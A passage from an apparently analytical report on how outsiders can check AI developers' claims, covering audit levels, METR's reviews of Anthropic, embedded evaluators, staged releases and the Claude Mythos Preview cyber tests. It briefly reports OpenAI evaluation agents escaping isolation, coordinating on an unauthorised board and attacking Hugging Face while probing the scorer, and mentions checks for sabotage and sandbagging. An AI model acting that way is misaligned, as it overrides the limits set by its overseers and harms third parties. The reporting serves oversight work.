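| 1, limited | Several versions of a model, used through an ordinary interface, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company states about itself | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Part of the model's inner workings, samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, staff interviews | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Months; $1 million or more |
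| 3, high | Every model, including its weights, with continuous monitoring and authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | All of this, plus short-notice inspections of buildings and tests of the hardware | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

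In January 2026 the paper described level 1 as achievable and level 2 as likely to become achievable by the middle of the year, if companies and auditors invested in ways to protect secrets. It described level 3 as very difficult at best and level 4 as infeasible.

The main technical obstacle at level 3 is accounting for computing power. To be sure that a company hasn't left a large training run out of its records, an auditor needs logs that show what all its chips were doing and that the company can't secretly alter. At lower levels the auditor usually has to accept the company's word about this. Level 3 also requires several accredited auditors, and someone other than the company has to pay them.

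Level 4 is meant to withstand a company or country that is trying hard to cheat. It would need chips that can attest to what they ran, and auditors would take some hardware apart to look for tampering. Researchers have already forged such attestations with cheap equipment, so this part is a long way from ready. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they were unsure of both dates.

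### From safety claims to capability claims

The scheme is for claims about safety and security. A safety auditor worries that the company is hiding a dangerous ability, while someone reviewing a capability claim worries that it is hiding failures, costs or human help. Many of the same records are useful to both.

At the hypothetical drug company, a level 1 reviewer could try the model but would have to accept the company's account of how it found the molecule. A level 2 reviewer could read a sample of the logs, interview the chemists and rerun some of the company's tests. The reviewer would probably discover the four hundred discarded candidates, because Brundage and colleagues expect a level 2 audit to detect a company that reports only its favourable results. The audit would probably not catch a company that kept a second set of records to show reviewers.

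Safety auditors use computing records to look for secret training runs, but reviewers can also use them to see how many attempts a success took. If a company says that its model solved a problem for $2,000, and the records show $400,000 of computing on that problem in the same month, the reviewers can ask whether the difference went to failed attempts.

Other parts of the scheme matter less. A safety auditor has to check whether a model is deliberately underperforming, but this is seldom a concern when the company wants to show the model at its best. Even a level 4 audit would provide very little evidence of sufficiency, because a developer's records can't show how quickly hospitals and factories will change.

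The paper also proposes that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. This is fairer than having the public assume the worst about every silent company, because an auditor bound to confidentiality can hear the company's reason and judge it.

### What companies have let reviewers see

METR has done most of the published reviews. In October 2025 it reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its own models would sabotage its work, and it agreed with Anthropic's assessment. METR had more access than in any of its earlier evaluations. It read the unredacted report, so it could also tell readers about Anthropic's redactions in the public version. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a plan to assess whole companies regularly in this way, instead of one model at a time.

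The first such exercise covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, which is very useful to know for readers who can't see the redacted parts.

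Ajeya Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that the exercise was tightly constrained. METR had to justify in advance how every question related to the risk of misaligned AI, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. Cotra's friend compared it to checking a building's security by asking the owner whether he knew of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss the material, and when other experts saw it, they raised many points the group had missed.

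A review can also go against the company. The section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI that automates research relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) found the company's case inadequately supported. It wanted a larger sample and more finely graded answers, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". The company had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it. METR had more information than readers of the public report, few of whom could have caught the miscounted answer. It saw five passages missing from the public report and, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a confidential supplement with the survey questions and some results of internal monitoring.

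The reviews of the Hugging Face incident examined something that had already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another in a cybersecurity evaluation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July. METR and Redwood Research published reports on 26 August, so they had little more than five weeks to investigate. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less in stealing the answers.

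The evidence of authorship in this case is unusually good. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so outsiders didn't have to rely on OpenAI's word that it had happened. The reviewers could then follow the agents' messages and reasoning to see who did what. A company that wants credit for a discovery should be able to produce a similar record.

### Claims about a company's own research

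The hardest claims to review are those about how much AI helps a developer build its next AI, because that work happens inside the company, on tasks that outsiders never see. These claims matter a great deal, since a system that greatly speeds up AI research could lead to the other abilities a transformative AI needs.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of this work. According to the index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was still working under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The same month, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can work under human direction to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A person had still needed to intervene in more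 than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

A figure like 26% depends heavily on how one weights the tasks. Suppose a company's AI leads 26 tasks that take two hours each, and people lead 74 that take twenty hours each. The AI leads 26% of the tasks, but those tasks account for only about 3% of the hours. Hours are an imperfect measure too, since one good idea may be worth more than a month of routine work.

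Counting code has similar problems. The Decoder (2026) reports that Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before they had coding agents, but that the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the real gain. If writing code took half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, the researcher would finish a project only about 1.8 times as fast. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried several economic models and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

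Staff surveys are weaker evidence still, because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees was that Claude Mythos Preview had quadrupled their output. By October, users of the best internal model put their gain at about twelvefold on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But in a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used the AI tools of the time, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

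### The case for doubt

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that AI is much less useful in real research than benchmarks suggest. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own internal work. At Google, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. At OpenAI, it has the same success rate on tasks of about sixteen minutes, a figure adjusted upward to account for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks. Task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

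These numbers usefully correct the idea of an AI working alone for a week, but 80% is a strict standard. Under METR's formula with *b* equal to 1, a system that succeeds 80% of the time on sixteen-minute tasks succeeds half the time on tasks of a little over an hour. Naam also acknowledges that METR times generally skilled programmers, and that a specialist may do the same task up to ten times faster, which would explain part of the gap. Researchers choose which tasks to give the AI and may pick harder ones as it improves, so its success rate on half-hour tasks could stay flat while its ability grows.

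Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the claim from outside. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors, who were well placed to judge because they had done the research themselves, rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result. However, two failures out of two are compatible with a true success rate as high as 78%, and the developers of both models have since released stronger ones.

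### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic's research is the most thorough attempt so far to answer such a question from inside a company. It ran from 12 August to 29 October and was published on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

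In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's account of what it saw at Anthropic. Anthropic provided scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing use, headcounts, code statistics, staff surveys and documents on research the AI had done autonomously. METR also held about fifteen interviews, which by agreement excluded the most sensitive topics. Judging by its duration and access, this looks like a level 2 review. METR worked largely from data that Anthropic had collected, including Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores.

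On that index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was. If that guess is right, AI added about 0.7 times the earlier pace, and without it Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. That effect is important but far smaller than twelvefold. METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence.

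Anthropic's published estimates had been lower. It estimated a speed-up of 1.5 or more in its September system card for Opus 5.5, and 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. METR also compared a public risk report from August with the private version and other confidential data, and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outside tests of released models could not have revealed this understatement.

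The cause of the acceleration is less certain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that greater spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it. He also points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Both findings could be right, because a company can also spend more on staff and small experiments. METR saw data on headcount and experiments, but readers can't check how it used that data.

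Readers can't check METR's work because Anthropic had the right to redact anything. METR submitted about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could only tell readers that this had happened and which findings depended on the missing parts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but thinks that publishing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and notes that OpenAI has published far more detail about its own work.

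McCandlish's reason is serious, but it applies to only some of the information a reader would want. A list of training improvements could help a rival, but it is much harder to see how a rival would benefit from knowing how often two reviewers agreed about who led a project.

METR's conclusion still deserves a good deal of weight. According to thezvi, its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and reviewers who change their minds are more persuasive than ones who confirm what they already believed. But METR admits that its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, so another month of access might have changed it again.

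### Records that would settle it

A reviewer who wanted to test a figure like Anthropic's 26% could proceed as follows:

1. Get the complete list of research projects for a period that has already ended, including the abandoned ones, and check it against the computing records so that nothing large is missing.
2. Draw 100 projects at random, without telling the company beforehand which records to prepare.
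3. For each, read the agents' logs, the staff's messages and the history of the code, to find out who proposed the idea, who noticed the mistakes and who decided to continue.
4. Have two outside researchers rate each project separately, without seeing the ratings that Claude gave.
5. Find out which results the company actually used in its next model, and how much worse the model is without them.

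If the outsiders agreed that Claude had led 26 of the 100 projects, the true share would probably lie between about 18% and 35%. If they found only ten, the company's rating method would be overcounting the projects Claude led. The reviewers could publish the totals without describing any of the projects.

To measure how much AI speeds up the whole company, the company could pick some teams at random, have them work for two months with last year's models, and compare them with the rest. The slower teams would complain, and the trial would slow down a company in a race, though only by a few days if it involved a tenth of the teams. That delay would be justified because a claim that AI has doubled the pace of the company's research is worth billions of dollars.

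### Evaluators with a desk in the building

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, so they can follow a model through training instead of having to send in a list of questions. This would address much of Cotra's complaint.

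Anthropic was the first developer to invite reviewers in. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on 18 September that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported in October that a team from METR had begun to get employee-like access. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, the team has six people and can't access users' data, legal matters or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't forbid publication, and can ask for redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand. These terms are much better than those METR had for its November report, which was part of a separate, earlier arrangement.

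OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge, because evaluators get only the access each assessment needs instead of the access an employee has.

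OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

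Staff may not talk freely to reviewers. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak (Formosa Deportiva, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Whoever is right, a reviewer should give less weight to reassurances from staff who are worried about their jobs.

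Review teams can also be too small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is probably right about auditing a whole company's safety, but checking a single capability claim is a much smaller job. Six people could examine 100 projects in four months if each person read about one a week.

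Neither company has yet asked its embedded evaluators to test a claim that its AI is transformative. OpenAI's first assessments are about alignment and safeguards. But the same desks, passes and confidentiality agreements would also work for a capability review, and a developer that expects to make such a claim would save months by arranging them in advance.

### How DARPA examines quantum computers

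The US government already runs a review of this kind for quantum computers. Companies have promised useful ones for years, but their claims are hard for outsiders to judge because the important engineering is secret. In 2024 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research, launched the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative to find out whether any company can build a quantum computer by 2033 that is worth more than it costs to run.

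The examination has three stages. In Stage A, which lasts about six months, a company explains on paper what it intends to build and why it should work. In Stage B, which takes about a year, a government team looks for reasons the company's detailed research plan might fail. In Stage C, the team tests the company's hardware. The team draws on specialists from national laboratories and other research centres, and the companies' secrets stay confidential. DARPA chose nearly twenty companies for the first stage and had announced by November 2025 that eleven would enter the second.

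A similar scheme for AI could begin with a written claim and a list of the evidence for it. This step would take little effort and would rule out the weakest claims. Only companies that passed it would have to open their logs, and only those that passed the second round would have to let the government's team run the system. Each company would reveal its most valuable secrets only after the reviewers had found good reason to ask for them. The public would learn which companies had advanced, which is useful to know even without the reasons.

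DARPA also fixed its standard of success in advance, and the government pays the companies to take part, so companies can't pick a lenient reviewer or redefine success afterwards. A quantum computer takes years to build, but an AI company may replace its best model before a six-month first stage is over. For AI, the stages would therefore have to last weeks and follow the company's latest system instead of a single model.

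A government team isn't fully neutral. Officials might want a powerful system for the armed forces, or hesitate to say that a company they had backed was wrong. Foreign governments would have little reason to believe an American team. A panel from several countries would be more convincing to them, but it would also reveal the company's secrets to more people.

### Can a reviewer be independent?

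A developer normally chooses its reviewers and often pays them. Skeptics object that this gives reviewers a strong reason to write favorable reports. Even a reviewer who tries to be fair will know that the company may not invite them back after a harsh report.

Part of the danger is that the company can choose which reviews to publish. Suppose a reviewer would approve a false claim one time in five and a true claim nine times in ten. One favourable review then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. But if the company can quietly ask five such reviewers and publish only a report it likes, it has a 67% chance of getting at least one approval for a false claim, and the ratio falls to about 1.5. Requiring the company to announce each reviewer before the work begins can guard against this, because readers can then notice if a report never appears.

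METR avoids the most obvious conflict by taking no payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts access to the companies' models and free use of them, as it discloses in *Featured Research*. It also needs the companies' goodwill to do its work. The miscounted survey answer and the finding that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration suggest that this dependence hasn't made METR timid. Accenture, by contrast, makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no shares in it, but admits that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

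Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and avoid relying on any one client for much of their income, and that staff wait before moving between an auditor and a company it has audited. A public body would supervise the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the accountants who audit American companies. They also want the industry to find ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the audited company. One way would be for every developer to pay into a common fund and for the public body to assign the auditors.

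Each remedy has a drawback. Few people understand frontier AI well enough to review it, and many of them have worked for one of the companies or hope to, so a strict waiting period would exclude some of the best reviewers. A common fund would remove the link between a particular report and a particular fee, but if only a handful of developers paid into it, they could still jointly press for lenient reviews. Supervision of auditors hasn't prevented every accounting scandal.

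An easier safeguard is to let a critic choose part of the evidence. If Anthropic invited Naam to pick twenty of the hundred projects, or to name one of the reviewers, his complaint about redactions would be much weaker. He might still disagree with the result, but he couldn't say that the company had hidden the awkward projects. A rival's employee would be a riskier choice, since he would go back to work knowing confidential information about Anthropic. A retired researcher known for doubting the company would have almost as much expertise and no competing employer to share the information with.

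## Briefings and limited release to chosen people

Even a quick review takes weeks, and a developer may want certain people to know about its system sooner. It can hold a briefing, a presentation to chosen people in which the developer decides what they see. It can also make a limited release, giving the model to selected organisations before or instead of a public launch. A limited release is usually much better evidence, because recipients can try the model on their own problems.

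### Why tell some people first

The best reason to limit a briefing or release to chosen people is to give them time to repair weaknesses. If a model can find security flaws in the software that banks run on, the banks need to fix those flaws before criminals get a similar model. Telling fewer people also gives rivals and thieves less information to use.

A small audience can also check a startling claim before it moves markets. Shares of gene-editing companies fell after Anthropic's enzyme announcement. An announcement that AI can do half of all office work would have a far larger effect, even if it later proved wrong.

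A company with nothing special to show might also like small audiences, since nobody outside the room can contradict it. So the fact that a briefing took place is hardly evidence that the company has built a transformative AI. Outsiders need to know what the guests could check and whether they are free to talk about what they found.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. GPT-2 could often write several coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it was withholding the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online or produce spam and abuse in bulk. It published a technical paper and a version of the model about a twelfth of the size.

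OpenAI called this an experiment and wasn't sure it was making the right decision. It knew that other researchers could rebuild the model and mainly hoped to gain time.

At first, outsiders had to judge the full GPT-2 model from OpenAI's test scores and sample texts. OpenAI disclosed that it had picked the samples by hand and that a good one usually took a few tries. The best-known sample, a story about English-speaking unicorns, shocked a former OpenAI intern who remembered searching an earlier system's output for a single plausible sentence, according to KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019).

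VentureBeat pointed out that other researchers couldn't fully verify or replicate the results. The digital-rights group EFF warned that hinting at dangers without backing them up was risky, and other critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. In the AI magazine The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* urged the company to publish everything, while *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended its caution.

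OpenAI then released larger versions in May, August and November, while outside partners studied the ones it was still withholding. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's texts were. The three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, so the full model was barely more credible than the August release. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

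When OpenAI released the full model in November, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted it couldn't be aware of every threat. It had already concluded that releasing models in stages and sharing them with partners was likely to be "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI" (OpenAI, 2019).

Once OpenAI released the full model, anyone could download it and test how well it wrote. The claim about danger is harder to assess. Other developers had published larger models by then, apparently without causing a large increase in fake news, which suggests that OpenAI had overestimated the danger of this one. But the delay may also have prevented some harm, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

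OpenAI's partners depended on the company for access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets a model early, so that testers needn't worry about losing access. Leaks can also undermine a staged release. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days (*The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023).

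### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it didn't plan to put on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company claimed that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding such flaws and using them to make programs do things their makers never intended.

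Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It promised a public report within 90 days. It was also discussing the model with US officials.

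Readers could check very little of this. Software makers had fixed a few of the flaws, including the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, so Anthropic could describe those in detail. But Carlini and colleagues reported for Anthropic that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed. Anthropic published only hashes of some of these, and conceded that the secrecy made some of its claims difficult to verify.

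Even the figure of "thousands" was partly an estimate. Contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic assumed the remaining reports would be about as good.

### What the critics said

Gary Marcus argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that Anthropic had made its test easier than real life by turning off "sandboxing", that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models.

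The first objection concerns an experiment with the Firefox browser. Anthropic gave Mythos 50 groups of crashes that its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and five attempts at each. Mythos produced a working exploit in 181 of the 250 attempts, or 72.4%. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that stops malicious code on a web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Flyingpenguin's blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* used Anthropic's own system card to point out another weakness, that nearly all the successes relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla had already fixed. Without those bugs, the success rate fell to 4.4%.

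These points are fair against anyone who read 72% as the chance of breaking into a real browser. The experiment is better evidence that Mythos had improved on Opus 4.6, which was given the same bugs and rarely exploited any of them. An attacker also needs only one way in. But the success rate depends so heavily on two bugs that it is weak evidence of how well Mythos would do with others. Carlini and colleagues also described an exploit that escaped a browser's sandbox, which would have answered Marcus's objection if outsiders had been able to examine it.

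The computer scientist Cal Newport made a broader case in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*. He noted that researchers had got GPT-4 to exploit 87% of a set of known flaws in 2024, and that Anthropic had credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 previously unknown ones. On a well-known security benchmark, Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which Newport considered solid incremental progress. The same scores mean that Mythos failed about half as often. Neither reading helps much in judging Anthropic's main claim, because the benchmark describes each flaw to the model beforehand and so can't show how well the model finds unknown flaws.

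Marcus's second objection drew support from AISLE, a security startup that tested whether small, cheap models could detect some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight models detected one in the operating system FreeBSD. But AISLE had given them the faulty piece of code directly, often with a hint, as it acknowledged in a passage that a reader quoted under Newport's article. Spotting a flaw in code that somebody has already selected is much easier than finding it among millions of lines.

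The flyingpenguin post, published six days after the launch, also complained that no partner had confirmed any specific finding and that Anthropic was compensating its partners with free use of the product they were endorsing. The security researcher Bruce Schneier agreed that the alarm was mostly "marketing hype". Newport advised readers to discount AI companies' claims almost entirely until someone had verified them independently.

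### The UK government's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to Mythos and published its own results. Its first tests were "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025.

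AISI also built two practice networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model could carry out a whole attack. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial plant's network. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

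| Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | 95% interval for its true success rate | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | about 7–65% | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | about 26–88% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | about 7–65% | Never |

The two intervals for Mythos overlap a great deal, so the rise from three successes to six could easily be luck. If both versions were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of their nine successes in twenty attempts about 18% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, makes a real improvement more likely.

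The news site DIGIT treated the first result as a reality check, noting that Mythos had finished the attack only three times in ten and had got stuck on Cooling Tower (Quinn, *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*). That success rate is little comfort to a security official, since someone who ran the same attack on ten such networks would expect to take over three.

The more important limitation is that the networks in AISI's ranges had no security staff or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

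### How the first claims held up

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend (with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months) and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. The earlier dispute arose partly because some people had tested an early version of Mythos about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners had a much stronger one.

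The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic helped to found, instead considers the latest models to be in line with long-term trends. But its example is a benchmark of general software engineering, so both assessments could be right.

Epoch was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations published more than three and a half times as many serious flaws as in a typical month of 2025. Anthropic's free credits could explain much of that increase, because searching harder with an older model would also have found more. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, heavily checked software for transferring data. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos did better than the tools he already used.

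Partners eventually reported specific results. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had helped it find in an earlier version. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs and judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. These figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026), but both companies know their own software and would be embarrassed if the bugs weren't there.

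The same update gives better evidence for the word "thousands". By then, six outside security firms, with a little help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos had rated as serious. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were serious. If the same proportion held for all 6,202 flaws that Mythos had rated as serious, nearly 3,900 would be. Anthropic's original claim was roughly right about the number of serious flaws, although Mythos tended to overrate their severity.

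In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch. Of the flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 fixed flaws, but the ledger listed 202. The ledger also listed 245 withdrawn findings, which made Garrity doubt Anthropic's claim that over 91% of findings were real.

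The ledger is still too incomplete to settle that doubt. Of the 449 findings that had reached an outcome, 55% were withdrawals or duplicates. But 2,287 were still pending, and fixing a real flaw takes longer than withdrawing a false one. If all the pending findings were real, 91% of all findings would be real, almost exactly the rate Anthropic claimed.

In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was still asking people to trust it. He was right that outsiders couldn't see most of the evidence, but by then the government testers and outside firms had seen enough to rule out that Mythos was mostly hype.

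It is less clear whether the model had been too dangerous to release. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, which was nearly as good on many tests, without causing a catastrophe. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus mocked Anthropic for adding some guardrails after two months and selling the model to anyone. Anthropic did restrict the version called Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. The guardrails might have made the model safe enough to release, but a company that had exaggerated the danger would probably have done much the same.

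### Briefing officials

Officials have often seen AI systems before the public did. In August 2024 the news site The Information reported, citing a person with direct knowledge of the meetings, that OpenAI had shown a model code-named Strawberry to US national security officials that summer. One anonymous source is fairly thin evidence, and the public hasn't learned which tasks the officials saw or who chose them. The officials could have judged whether a particular answer was right, but a demonstration couldn't have shown them how often the model was wrong. In September OpenAI released a preview of the model as o1, which anyone could test.

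Officials can judge a claim much better when it is about something they can check. During the talks about Mythos, they could have asked for the details of a few secret flaws and had government specialists try to reproduce them. An expert can often reproduce a flaw in days without learning how Anthropic trained the model.

On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council and warned that AI could be a risk to everyone, according to the Associated Press. Diplomats can't verify a technical claim by listening to speeches. The similar warnings from two rivals were some evidence, but both men have an interest in persuading governments that their products are powerful. The diplomats would have learned more if two of their own scientists had spent a day with each company's best model.

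In the United States, deliberately misleading a federal agency about something important is a crime, so a company takes a greater risk by lying in a government meeting than by exaggerating on X. This can make a private statement to officials more credible than a public one, but a developer could still sincerely overestimate its own system.

Senior guests can also be the easiest to fool. *Bad Blood* (2018), by the journalist John Carreyrou, describes Vice President Joe Biden's 2015 visit to the blood-testing company Theranos. The company showed him a room full of its devices, set up to look like a working laboratory, and Biden praised it as the laboratory of the future. He had no way to tell that Theranos was running most of its tests on other companies' machines. A technician could have learned more by having the devices test a blood sample of known composition.

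### How to make a briefing convincing

A demonstration is weak evidence mainly because the company can rehearse. Suppose a system succeeds at only one research task in ten. The company could try a hundred tasks, find about ten that the system can do, and show guests those ten without a failure. If the guests brought ten similar tasks instead, the system would have about a 0.16% chance of completing five or more, compared with 99% for a system that succeeded 80% of the time.

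A briefing that deserved to change people's minds could go as follows:

1. The developer announces the date and the guest list beforehand. It picks half the guests, and a neutral body like the proposed staged release board picks the rest.
2. Each guest brings two or three tasks from their own unpublished work, which the developer hasn't seen.
3. The system attempts all of them overnight while a few guests stay to watch. The developer's staff don't touch the prompts.
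4. In the morning the guests see every answer, including the failures, and the cost of each attempt.
5. Each guest may then publish an opinion. They agree beforehand to leave out a short list of things, such as unfixed security flaws and details of the training method.

This would be a small outside test with twenty guests and fifty tasks, subject to the usual conditions for a sound test. It would be less thorough than METR's work, but the guests could finish it in two days, and the guests would include people whom ministers and scientists already trust.

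At least a quarter of the guests should be skeptics. A critic's approval is much stronger evidence than a partner's, as with Thomas Bloom and the Erdős problems. Stenberg's report on curl was similarly useful because he evidently felt free to say he was unimpressed. Someone like Schneier could bring a program he had already searched for flaws and see whether the model found the ones he knew about and any he had missed.

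Whether guests can speak freely afterwards matters as much as who is invited. If twenty eminent people sign non-disclosure agreements, the public learns only that they attended. If the company then quotes the three most impressed guests, readers may think that all twenty agreed. Readers can judge that praise better if other guests are free to say, for example, that the AI failed both of the tasks they gave it.

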